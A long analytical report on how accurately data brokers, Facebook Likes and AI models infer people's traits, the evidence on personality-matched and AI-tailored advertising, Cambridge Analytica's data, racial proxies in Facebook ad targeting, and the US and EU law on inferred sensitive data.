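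Being missing from brokers' data does people little harm if it only means they see fewer well-targeted ads, and Tucker points out that it can protect them from surveillance. It matters more when lenders or insurers use the data, as many do. A wrong profile can be worse than none. Lowcock, a marketer, told the news site The Record that brokers had wrongly listed him as a heavy drinker, a smoker and a keen participant in extreme sports.

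### Audits from 2025 and 2026

More recent audits have focused on the links between records. Advertisers on internet-connected televisions often find households by IP address, the number that identifies a home's internet connection. Truthset's *The Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) compared the links sold by six data providers with the records of internet and television companies, which know the correct links. The links from IP address to postal address were correct 13% of the time on average, and no provider exceeded 18%. Providers agreed on only 6.4% of these links.

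Truthset multiplies this 13% by earlier estimates for the later steps (51% for linking emails to postal addresses and 43% for demographic facts) and concludes that three cents of every advertising dollar reach the intended audience. The figure from Truthset, which sells data checking, overstates the waste because an ad sent to the wrong home may still reach the right sort of person. Suppose 3% of ads get to the right person through correct data and the rest land at random. If the target is men aged 25 to 54, about 29% of the ads will reach one, far more than 3%. But the lift over random placement is only 1.08, so the data have contributed almost nothing.

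*Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (Konitzer and Rothschild, 2026) examined links that two companies, LiveRamp and Kochava, had made between voter records and mobile phones. Konitzer and Rothschild compared the age and gender that the phones' users gave in surveys with the age and gender in the linked voter records. Both agreed in 21.8% of LiveRamp's links, though only 119 were checked, and in 23.6% of the links that Kochava described as matching an individual. The links date from 2019 and 2020, so they don't show how either company performs now.

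Some wrong links agree by luck. With five age brackets and two genders, Konitzer and Rothschild assume that this happens 10% of the time:

share that agree = share correct + 0.10 × (1 − share correct)

Solving this gives correct-link rates of about 13% for LiveRamp and 15% for Kochava. LiveRamp had returned phones for 65% of the voter records. Such companies advertise this match rate, and they can raise it by accepting weaker matches. In Konitzer and Rothschild's example, a retailer submits 100,000 customers to two companies. One matches 90% of them, with 15% of the matches correct, and reaches 13,500 customers. The other matches 40%, with 90% correct, and reaches 36,000.

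The large advertising platforms hold much more data about their users than brokers do, but according to *Into the Unknown* (2026), they publish no estimates of how accurate their demographic labels are, and outside audits disagree. AI may make such inferences more accurate. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes a prototype that infers people's characteristics from the data on their phones. Users rated 48.8% of its inferences completely accurate. The paper compares this with the 24.4% that brokers scored in 2019, but the brokers had to find men in one age range, while the prototype made many kinds of inference, so the two figures aren't comparable. The prototype's lift can't be calculated without the base rates for its inferences.

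These tests covered age, gender, jobs and interests, which researchers can check against a record or a simple question. None measured values, so the results bear on values only by inference. To sell a list of people who value security, a broker would have to infer the value from browsing and then link it to the right person. Suppose it inferred the value perfectly, 30% of people held it strongly, and 15% of the links were correct while the rest led to random people. The hit rate would be 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.30), or about 41%, a lift of 1.35. The lift would be lower with real browsing data, because someone who reads about flights to Lisbon may want excitement or may be planning to visit family.

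## Facebook Likes, personality-matched advertising and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook Likes gave researchers a cleaner record than a broker's browsing data, because people click the Like button while logged in to their own accounts, even on a computer they share with family. Users can like a band, a film, a brand or a phrase, such as "Making People Laugh". In 2007 David Stillwell, a researcher at Cambridge University, created myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered people real personality tests and encouraged them to share their profiles and Likes. Michal Kosinski, then a PhD student at Cambridge, joined him. *The Science Behind Cambridge Analytica* (Andrews, 2018) puts their eventual database at 3 million profiles.

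### From Likes to trait scores

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from 58,466 American volunteers. They made a table with one row per user and one column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell was 1 if the user had liked the item and 0 otherwise. Users had 170 Likes on average, so about 99.7% of the cells were zeros.

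A regression on the raw table would have had nearly as many predictors as people, and would have fitted accidents in the data. The researchers therefore compressed the table first, using singular-value decomposition, which approximates a large table as the product of three smaller ones:

table of Likes ≈ U × S × Vᵀ

They kept 100 components, which are patterns of Likes that tend to occur together. V holds the weight of each Like in each pattern, S holds the importance of each pattern, and U holds each user's score on each pattern. If people who like *Stargate* also tend to like "Computers", both will have large weights in the same component, and someone who has liked only one of them will still get a score on that component. This step uses no information about personality.

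Personality comes in at the next step, an ordinary regression on each user's component scores, C₁ to C₁₀₀:

openness = a + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + … + b₁₀₀C₁₀₀

A 20-item Big Five questionnaire supplied the openness scores. To check the predictions on new people, the researchers split the users into ten groups, estimated the weights from nine and predicted the scores in the tenth, then repeated this for each group. They used logistic regression for attributes with two categories, sometimes with only 30 components.

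| Attribute | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Age | correlation of 0.75 |
| Openness | correlation of 0.43 |
| Extraversion | correlation of 0.40 |
| Intelligence | correlation of 0.39 |
| Other three Big Five traits and life satisfaction | correlations of 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Black or white American | 95% |
| Man or woman | 93% |
| Gay or straight, men | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | 82% |
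| Gay or straight, women | 75% |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs and cigarettes | 65% to 73% |
| Parents together until the user was 21 | 60% |

The 85% means that, given a random Democrat and a random Republican, the model has an 85% chance of telling which is which. Finding members of a small group is much harder. Based on their profiles, only 4.3% of the men counted as gay. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that selects half of the gay men also selects about 5% of the straight men. About two thirds of the men selected are then straight, even though the share of gay men among them is about 7 times the share among all the men (the lift).

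Likes predicted openness with a correlation of 0.43, close to the questionnaire's test-retest reliability of 0.50, and Kosinski and colleagues concluded that Likes are roughly as informative as the test. Their conclusion is fair, but 0.50 is a low reliability to match. Revelle and Condon's formula gives the questionnaire a correlation of √0.50, or 0.71, with the true score, and Likes a correlation of 0.43 ÷ 0.71, or 0.61. For the other traits, the correlations were only about half the questionnaire's reliability.

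Likes also predict age and gender very well, and both are related to personality, so the 2013 accuracies don't show how much Likes add to what age and gender already predict. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) tested this directly for income in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*. Among 2,623 Americans, Likes and status updates explained 6% to 16% of the variation in income beyond what a range of demographic facts explained.

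### Computers and friends

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared personality predictions based on Facebook Likes with the opinions of people's Facebook friends. The 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, while friends' answers to a questionnaire about them correlated at 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge, the computer needed ten Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 to be more accurate than a friend or housemate, 150 than a parent or sibling, and 300 than a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

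"Accuracy" here means agreement with what people say about themselves. A wife who rates her husband as less agreeable than he rates himself is scored as less accurate, although she may be right. Youyou and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing how well the judgements predicted other facts about people's lives, such as substance use and physical health. The computer's judgements predicted these better than the friends' did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' own scores.

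A correlation of 0.56 is high for this kind of work. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (2024) summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion across social media studies. The longer and more reliable questionnaire probably explains part of the difference.

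### Three advertising campaigns

A trait score is useful to an advertiser only if people with different scores respond to different ads. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested this with three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people.

Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes but not by their personality. The researchers used the myPersonality data to find the average extraversion of everyone who had liked a given page, then chose the eight suitable Likes with the highest averages and the eight with the lowest. Each had at least 400 followers in the data and near-average scores on the other four traits. Advertisers could combine Likes only with "or", so a single Like was enough to put someone in an audience.

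These audiences did not differ much in personality. Followers of the extraverted Likes averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, and followers of the introverted Likes averaged 0.20 below it. If extraversion varies as much among those followers as in the general population, 42% of the "introverted" audience were more extraverted than average. Matz and colleagues therefore regard their results as a conservative estimate of what a profile built from all of a person's Likes could achieve.

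The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. An ad for extraverts showed a woman dancing, with the slogan "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)". One for introverts showed a woman at a mirror, with the slogan "Beauty doesn't have to shout." The second campaign promoted a crossword app to Americans who scored high or low on openness. In both campaigns, each audience received matched and mismatched ads. The third campaign advertised a mobile game to women who liked similar games, an audience that was slightly introverted on average. It compared the company's usual text, which promised intense action, with new text about winding down after a hard day.

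| Product | Audience | Ad | People reached | Purchases or installs | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics | Introverted | Matched | 762,197 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Cosmetics | Introverted | Mismatched | 762,218 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Cosmetics | Extraverted | Matched | 814,308 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Cosmetics | Extraverted | Mismatched | 791,270 | 90 | 11.4 |
| Crosswords | Low openness | Matched | 18,210 | 174 | 956 |
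| Crosswords | Low openness | Mismatched | 8,926 | 37 | 415 |
| Crosswords | High openness | Matched | 29,277 | 140 | 478 |
| Crosswords | High openness | Mismatched | 27,763 | 149 | 537 |
| Game | Slightly introverted | Tailored | 209,480 | 784 | 374 |
| Game | Slightly introverted | Usual | 324,770 | 1,053 | 324 |

In the cosmetics campaign, matched ads led to 238 purchases and mismatched ads to 152, with each type reaching about 1.6 million people. The rates were 15.1 and 9.8 purchases per 100,000 people, which gives the widely reported ratio of 1.54 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.90). The retailer gained about one extra sale for every 18,800 people who saw a matched ad instead of a mismatched one. This gain is small because few people buy anything because of an online ad, but it matters to a marketer, since the retailer spent about £8 per purchase on matched ads and £13 on mismatched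 ones.

The figures in the paper's summary, up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases, come from different campaigns. The matched cosmetics ads got no more clicks than the unmatched ones, while the matched crossword ads got 1.38 times as many clicks and 1.31 times as many installs.

A mismatched ad is also a weak baseline. An advertiser without personality data would presumably test both ads and show everybody the better one. For cosmetics, that was the quiet ad for introverts. With introverted and extraverted audiences of equal size, showing everyone that ad would have produced 13.6 buyers per 100,000 people, compared with 15.1 for matching. Matching therefore added about 11%, all of it from the extraverted audience, where the difference between the ads could be due to chance. For crosswords, the ad for people low in openness did at least as well as the other ad with both audiences,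 so matching added nothing. The game campaign is more relevant to a company's decision because it compared a tailored text with the one the company was already using. Installs rose by 15%. But the campaign had no extraverted audience, so the relaxed text may partly have been better for everyone, although Matz and colleagues report an additional analysis suggesting that this wasn't the whole explanation.

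### Facebook's choice of who saw each ad

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that these campaigns were not randomised experiments. The researchers chose the audiences and the ads, but Facebook decided which members of an audience saw which ad, based on who was predicted to respond. Braun and Schwartz (2021) call the resulting differences between the people who see each ad "divergent delivery".

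Such differences could produce the cosmetics result even if personality had no effect. Suppose keen buyers of cosmetics purchase at a rate of 40 per 100,000 and everyone else at a rate of 5, whichever ad they see. If keen buyers made up 29% of the people who saw matched ads and 14% of those who saw mismatched ads, the purchase rates would be about 15 and 10 per 100,000, close to those in the campaign.

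Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their findings. The study's design gives this claim some support. If the delivery system had found better customers for one of the ads, that ad would have done better with both audiences. The system could have imitated a matching effect only by finding better customers for the quiet ads among introverts and for the lively ads among extraverts. The results also held when the researchers controlled for age and, in the crossword campaign, gender.

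These arguments make the objection less likely to explain everything, but they don't remove it. A system that learns from early responses could well produce that pattern, for example if a few keen introverts click on the quiet ad and Facebook then looks for more people like them. The delivery system would then be enlarging a small real effect of matching. Controlling for age helps only if the people who saw the two ads differed in age and not, say, in how often they shop online. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, compared statistical adjustments of this kind with 15 randomised ad experiments at Facebook. The adjustments overestimated the effect of advertising, and in half of the studies they were wrong by a factor of three.

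The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) advises companies to keep using such comparisons if they only want to know which ad will do best on the same platform under the same conditions. The beauty retailer could therefore reasonably act on its results. But a psychologist who wants to know whether introverts prefer quiet ads needs a test that assigns people to ads at random.

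### How Cambridge Analytica got its data

Cambridge Analytica, the brand name of a British group of companies called SCL, sold this kind of targeting to political campaigns, including Donald Trump's in 2016. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities.

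The fullest public account of Cambridge Analytica's data is a letter to Parliament from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020). The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, whose app "thisisyourdigitallife" included a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app and gave it access to their Facebook data. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, unless the friends had restricted this in their privacy settings. Facebook estimated that Kogan's app gathered data on up to 87 million people, or 290 for every person who used it. In Britain, the app collected data on at least a million people through roughly a thousand users.

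Kogan could use the users' quiz answers and Likes to model how Likes relate to traits, as Kosinski and Stillwell had done, and then predict traits for the users' friends, who had never taken a quiz. In June 2014 his company, Global Science Research, signed a contract to sell the data, or scores derived from it, to SCL. The two companies matched the Facebook records to American voter files by name, date of birth and location, eventually covering about 30 million registered voters.

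The app users' friends never agreed to any of this, and most of them can't have known that the app existed. Facebook had announced in April 2014 that it would restrict apps' access to friends' data, and it rejected Kogan's request for an exemption because his plans would have broken its terms. But it left the app running through a grace period, and he kept collecting data for commercial use. The myPersonality researchers, by contrast, had asked people for access to their own Likes. Andrews notes that Kosinski never worked for Cambridge Analytica.

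Facebook later asked SCL to delete the data, and in April 2017 Nix signed a certificate that SCL had deleted all of it. The ICO found that staff had run searches and scripts to delete it but were unsure how well this had worked. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and Nix was disqualified for seven years from serving as a company director.

### What the company could do with it

SCL's marketing material advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this may have been an exaggeration. It found a partial list of the company's data from September 2015, in which the largest files covered 160 million people and held about 550 data points on each. Another file had 3,000 points on each of 100 million people. The Facebook data added about 570 Likes and ten psychological items for each of 30 million people. Someone in all of these files would have had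 only about 4,100 data points, ten of them psychological. Much of the rest came from commercial data brokers such as Acxiom and Experian, whose records are often wrong.

SCL's analysts downloaded free, widely used software, tried different models on each dataset, and kept the one that predicted best. The ICO found no sign of proprietary technology. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to build them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Mitchell's scoring key for VALS risked the same loss of accuracy. Internal messages show that some SCL staff doubted the predictions and worried that what the company's leaders said in public did not match what it did.

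Some of the predictions would also have given a campaign little new information. SCL's models used Likes for pages such as "National Rifle Association" and "Obama the worst president in US history" to predict whether people were Republicans, much like predicting sales of shotgun shells from "I like hunting".

The personality scores were more original, but they had to be accurate enough to use. Suppose a campaign wants to send frightening ads to the most neurotic fifth of voters, and its predictions match the average correlation for neuroticism in Azucar's meta-analysis, 0.33. About 35% of the people it selects will be in the top fifth on a questionnaire, roughly 1.7 times as many as with random selection. The ads must then work better on those people than a good ordinary ad would, and the better response must change votes, which is surely harder than getting people to install a crossword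 app. Nobody has published evidence that Cambridge Analytica managed this.

Nobody has shown that it failed, either. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but couldn't determine from the digital evidence which data went into which campaign. Some of the seized devices were damaged or encrypted, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. The regulator was more definite about the Brexit referendum, finding that Kogan had sold SCL data on American voters and that the company had done no more than early work on UK Independence Party membership data. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* lists the Vote Leave campaign among the company's clients, but the ICO's investigation doesn't support this.

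*Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical* (2021), a commentary for psychologists, asks in the rest of its title whether the affair was their science's "nuclear bomb" moment. The comparison assumes that the profiling worked. The company wronged the friends of Kogan's users by taking their data without asking, even if every profile was useless. But the scale of that wrong is not evidence that the profiles were effective, and the company's salesmen had good reason to let people think they were.

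### Tailored messages from language models

Language models have made tailoring much easier, since they can write a version of a message for each trait, or each reader, in seconds. Researchers can also randomly assign readers to messages, which avoids the problem with Facebook's delivery system.

In several of these experiments, tailored messages were more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, and found that messages ChatGPT had written for a person's psychological profile were more influential than non-personalised messages. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, compared political ads that matched people's personality with ads that did not. In three studies,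 the matched ads were still more persuasive when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, GPT-4 received a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. When one side was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with these facts beat human debaters 64.4% of the time. Without them, it did not do significantly better than people. This suggests that the facts helped, but both estimates were imprecise, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much.

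Larger experiments have found much smaller effects from tailoring. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts gave GPT-4 the demographic and political details of individual readers and asked it to write political messages for them. Among 8,587 people, the tailored messages changed opinions by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the experiment found no benefit from tailoring.

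The size of the experiments may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose an untailored message moves opinion by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and tailoring makes it 10% more effective, an extra 0.6 points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need nearly 18,000 people in each group to detect this difference reliably. Having each person rate several messages helps, but a study with a few hundred participants will still usually miss an effect this small. When it does find one, it will tend to overestimate its size. The choice of outcome measure also matters, because people may rate a message that suits them as more persuasive without changing their minds.

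In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The sample was large enough to measure small effects. Personalising the conversation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so, whoever it was talking to.

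## Race, health and belief inferred for advertising

Facebook never asked users their race, but Kosinski and colleagues had shown that Likes predicted race much better than they predicted personality. By 2016 Facebook was offering advertisers a similar inference called "ethnic affinity".

### Ethnic affinity labels

Facebook assigned people an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic affinity based on the pages and posts they had liked or otherwise engaged with. Advertisers could show an ad only to people with a given affinity, or exclude them. ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* tested the exclusion option in October 2016 by buying an ad that targeted house hunters and excluded anyone with one of the three affinities. Facebook approved it 15 minutes later. The ad did not offer housing, but a landlord who used the same settings would have risked breaking the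 Fair Housing Act of 1968, which bans housing ads that indicate a preference based on race, religion, sex and several other traits.

Facebook replied that an affinity is not the same as a race, although its ad-buying tool listed the labels under "Demographics". It also defended exclusion as a normal way to test ads. For example, an advertiser could leave people with Hispanic affinity out of an English-language campaign and see how it performed against one in Spanish. The labels can also help a small company that makes products for Black hair reach its customers cheaply, or help an employer whose applicants are nearly all white reach other people. Facebook could allow all of these uses without letting landlords exclude people by the same labels.

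Facebook maintained for years that advertisers, not the company, were responsible for obeying civil rights law. Rigel Oliveri, a law professor quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Facebook prevent racial discrimination in targeted advertising?*, argued that the law also applies to the publisher of an ad, and that Facebook was giving advertisers the means to exclude people.

### The labels and the census

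Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, studied the labels using ads they had bought in August 2017. For a week they showed visually identical ads for a federal careers programme to people in their twenties, with separate ads for each of the three affinities and for people with none of them. The ads reached more than 531,000 people in 192 media markets. Facebook reported how many people saw each ad in each market, and the researchers compared these counts with census figures.

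Ads aimed at each affinity reached more people in markets where more members of that racial or ethnic group lived, even after controlling for total population. The labels therefore contained a good deal of information about race. But matching totals don't show how often the labels were right about individuals. If a city has 10,000 young Black residents and Facebook gives 10,000 people the African-American label, the totals match even if 3,000 of those people aren't Black.

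The match also varied between states. Relative to the local Black population, the ads reached more people in states where slavery was legal in 1861. Facebook's estimates of audience size, which the researchers collected in 2019, showed the same pattern. In the former slave states, the audience with African-American affinity was 134% of the Black population of the same age, compared with 88% elsewhere. When the researchers specified no affinity, the audience was about the same size as the population in both groups of states.

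Matthew and colleagues think Black users in former slave states were easier to detect because they engaged with more distinctive content. Where a group makes up a larger share of the population, its members may form communities with shared interests, which show up in what they like. The pages most typical of Black users did have larger Black audiences in those states, relative to population. The Black share of the local population explained the gap, while unemployment, low incomes and poor economic mobility did not. But no market outside the former slave states had a Black share above 20%, so the data can't fully separate the effect of population share from other legacies of slavery.

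Easier detection can't be the whole explanation, because finding every Black user would only bring the figure to 100%. If the estimates are right, about a quarter of the people with the label in former slave states were not Black (34 ÷ 134). The estimates are rough because Facebook often gave only a range and the researchers counted audiences with no estimate as zero. Missing estimates were more common outside the former slave states, which exaggerates the gap.

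The extra reach was concentrated in lower-income areas, although data brokers' profiles tend to be less accurate for poorer people. That reach could help a jobs programme, but it could also help someone selling bad loans. Matthew and colleagues point out that companies have aimed menthol cigarettes and subprime loans at Black Americans.

### How a taste becomes a proxy

A proxy is a fact that stands in for another fact because the two tend to occur together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Facebook users are Black, and 40% of them like a page about gospel music, compared with 2% of the others. A landlord who excludes everyone who likes the page from an ad's audience removes 40 of the 100 Black users but only 18 of the 900 others.

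| Users | Black | Other | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| People who like the page | 40 | 18 | 69% |
| People who can still see the ad | 60 | 882 | 6.4% |

If the landlord excludes people who like any of three such pages, and liking one is unrelated to liking the others within each group, the Black share of the audience falls to 2.5%. The landlord can do this without knowing anyone's race. The people excluded can't easily complain, because they don't know about the ad.

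Newspapers faced a simpler version of this problem. After losing a Fair Housing Act case in 1989, the *New York Times* began screening housing ads for possible code words such as "near churches", and staff reviewed the ads its software flagged. Screening is harder for Facebook, where ProPublica found nearly 50,000 categories for classifying users.

Some proxies are also hard to recognise. Facebook gave pages an affinity score, calculated by dividing a page's popularity with a chosen audience by its popularity with all users. WaveBuilder, a brand of hair products for styles worn mostly by Black men, scored 212 among Black men aged 20 to 24. But Matthew and colleagues also found high scores for Champs Sports, a sportswear chain, and Irish Spring soap. No historically Black college appeared on the lists, although state universities did.

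The less obvious pages may partly be proxies for age, sex or place. The researchers chose audiences such as Black women in their early twenties in one state, while the score compared them with Facebook users of every age and both sexes. A clothes shop for young women could therefore score highly even if it was equally popular with Black and white women. Still, Matthew and colleagues are right that deleting the obvious pages wouldn't make the data neutral. Many weak clues can add up to a strong one, and someone who doesn't know users' race can't tell which clues to remove.

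### The US housing case

Facebook at first removed labels and options one at a time. After ProPublica's report, it withdrew ethnic affinity labels for certain types of ads, and later it stopped letting advertisers use them to exclude people. In March 2019 it settled with the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups. According to the Associated Press' *US charges Facebook with high-tech housing discrimination* (2019), it agreed to end targeting by age, gender and ZIP code for housing, job and credit ads.

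The US housing department, HUD (2019), charged Facebook with discrimination that same month. HUD objected that advertisers could exclude people interested in Hispanic culture or draw a red line around neighbourhoods on a map. It also objected to how Facebook delivered ads after advertisers had made their choices. Facebook's software grouped people with similar behaviour and predicted how they would respond to an ad. HUD argued that these groups could recreate protected classes and have the same effect as intentional exclusion, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everybody.

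In 2020 Facebook removed the affinity labels altogether, after journalists found a job ad aimed at people with African-American affinity. The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021) reported that advertisers could still choose people interested in "African-American culture" or "Historically black colleges and universities". Among the ads shown to a paid panel of users, the reporters found some that used such interests, from advertisers including a discount chain, a brandy maker and California's health department. None of the ads seemed to break civil rights law, and a health department may have good reason to address a particular community, but a dishonest landlord could have used the same interests to discriminate.

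The US Justice Department sued Meta (formerly Facebook) in June 2022 and settled immediately. It was the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty, and agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options that describe or relate to protected traits. For housing ads, it also gave up a tool that looked for people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. If a landlord's tenants are mostly white, people who resemble them online are likely to be mostly white too.

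### Correcting who sees an ad

The settlement also required Meta to change how it delivered housing ads. Its Variance Reduction System compares the people who see an ad with all the people eligible to see it:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of eligible audience − group's share of actual audience|

Both shares are based on impressions, the number of times people see ads. If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's impressions, but 60% of an ad's impressions go to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to shift delivery towards the group that has seen the ad too rarely. Meta had to keep the variance by race below 10% for 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions.

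Meta has to infer race to measure it. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) describes a method based on surnames and census data, with protections that prevent anyone from identifying individuals in the totals. The bidding software doesn't receive anyone's race. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, the result is no different from using race and gender directly. Hiding race from the software is a separate aim from making its results equal, which requires some information about race.

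Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf, hair care and insurance, and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, falling below 5% in 15 of them.

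However, the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In some pairs, both groups saw less of the ad. The measure also counts impressions instead of people, so it treats showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman as perfectly equal.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in 2023, but Imana and colleagues found that it had little effect on them. When they ran a hair-product ad without the correction, between 60% and 65% of the people who saw it were Black. Labelling it as a housing ad lowered this to about 43%, but labelling it as a job or credit ad lowered it only to between 55% and 60%. They tested a single ad with three audiences, so the exact figures may not apply to other ads. The Justice Department announced that court oversight of the housing system would last until 27 June 2026. Unless the court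 has extended that oversight, Meta now has more freedom to change the system, though the Fair Housing Act still applies.

### European law on inferred traits

American law mostly restricts what advertisers do in certain markets, such as housing, while European law also restricts the data they can use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveal race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, health or sexual orientation. A company needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to use these data.

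In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice decided that this protection covers indirect evidence. Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Recognizes Inferred Special Categories* describes the case, in which a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required an official's private interests to appear online, including his spouse's name, which could reveal his sexual orientation. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the ruling covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" a sensitive fact.

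A spouse's name is much stronger evidence than a Like, but the court's phrase sets no minimum probability. A broad reading could cover most shopping records, since buying halal meat suggests a religion and buying sugar-free food may suggest an illness, while a narrow reading could let a company escape the rule by keeping its guesses vague. The same problem arises with values, since a high score for tradition, one of Schwartz's ten values, might count as sensitive if it also indicated that a person was religious.

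A draft EU reform in 2025 would have narrowed the rule to protect only data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that this would have covered a statement like "I am Muslim" but not a pattern of visits to a clinic or a political website. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that the European Commission dropped the change from its final proposal that November, to the relief of the chair of the EU's data protection board.

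The proposal still contains an exception that would let sensitive data stay in AI systems if removing them would take disproportionate effort. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) argues that this exception would also weaken protection of inferred traits. Member states agreed their position on the reform on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the 2022 ruling remained in force.

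The EU's Digital Services Act adds a stricter rule for online platforms. Article 26(3) bans them from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data, even if users consent. The ban covers only paid ads, so it does not apply to hidden promotion by influencers. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes how auditors have checked compliance. At YouTube, they relied on a list of permitted targeting options that contained no sensitive categories. At Meta, they noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used. Neither check shows whether the delivery software infers on its own who is ill or religious, which is the problem HUD raised in 2019.

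Regulators can also use the GDPR against advertising companies that handle such data. On 2 October 2026 Norway, which applies the GDPR though it is not in the EU, fined Microsoft's advertising subsidiary Xandr. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* lists the rules on sensitive data among the legal grounds. The case followed a complaint about the dating app Grindr (Kaldestad, 2026, *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros following complaint*). Grindr is mainly for gay and bisexual men, so using it suggests a person's sexual orientation. Xandr had three weeks to appeal (Chen, 2026, *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*).

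### Sensitive segments in the United States

The United States has no general federal ban on inferring that someone is ill or religious. The Nation's *How Companies Turn Your Facebook Activity Into a Credit Score* mentions segments called "probably bipolar" and "gullible elderly". Credit law gives people rights over reports that lenders use to make decisions, but marketing scores were designed to fall outside it. Poverty isn't a protected trait, so a company may legally aim an expensive loan at people because they are poor.

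The Federal Trade Commission has used its general power against unfair business practices to fill part of this gap. In January 2024 it accused InMarket, a company that collects location data from phones, of sorting people without proper consent into nearly 2,000 segments, with names such as "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". The settlement banned InMarket from selling precise location data and from targeting people based on visits to sensitive places. That December, the commission accused another location company, Gravy Analytics, of selling inferences about people's health decisions, political activities and religious views. Both cases concerned how the companies obtained and used location data, so they don't establish a general rule against inferring the same traits from other sources.

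### Advertising based on conversations with assistants

People tell AI assistants things that a broker could only guess from their browsing. In October 2025 Meta announced that from December it would use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose posts and ads on its other services. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, race, philosophical beliefs or union membership to show ads. Users could adjust their ad preferences, but the only way to keep their conversations from being used like this was not to talk to the assistant. The change did not initially apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

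OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It chose ads by the topic of the conversation, and could also use the user's past chats and responses to ads. It said that advertisers would not see conversations or influence answers, and that ads would not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. Users could turn off personalisation and delete the data used for ads. People on the free plan could also turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. That same month, Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads.

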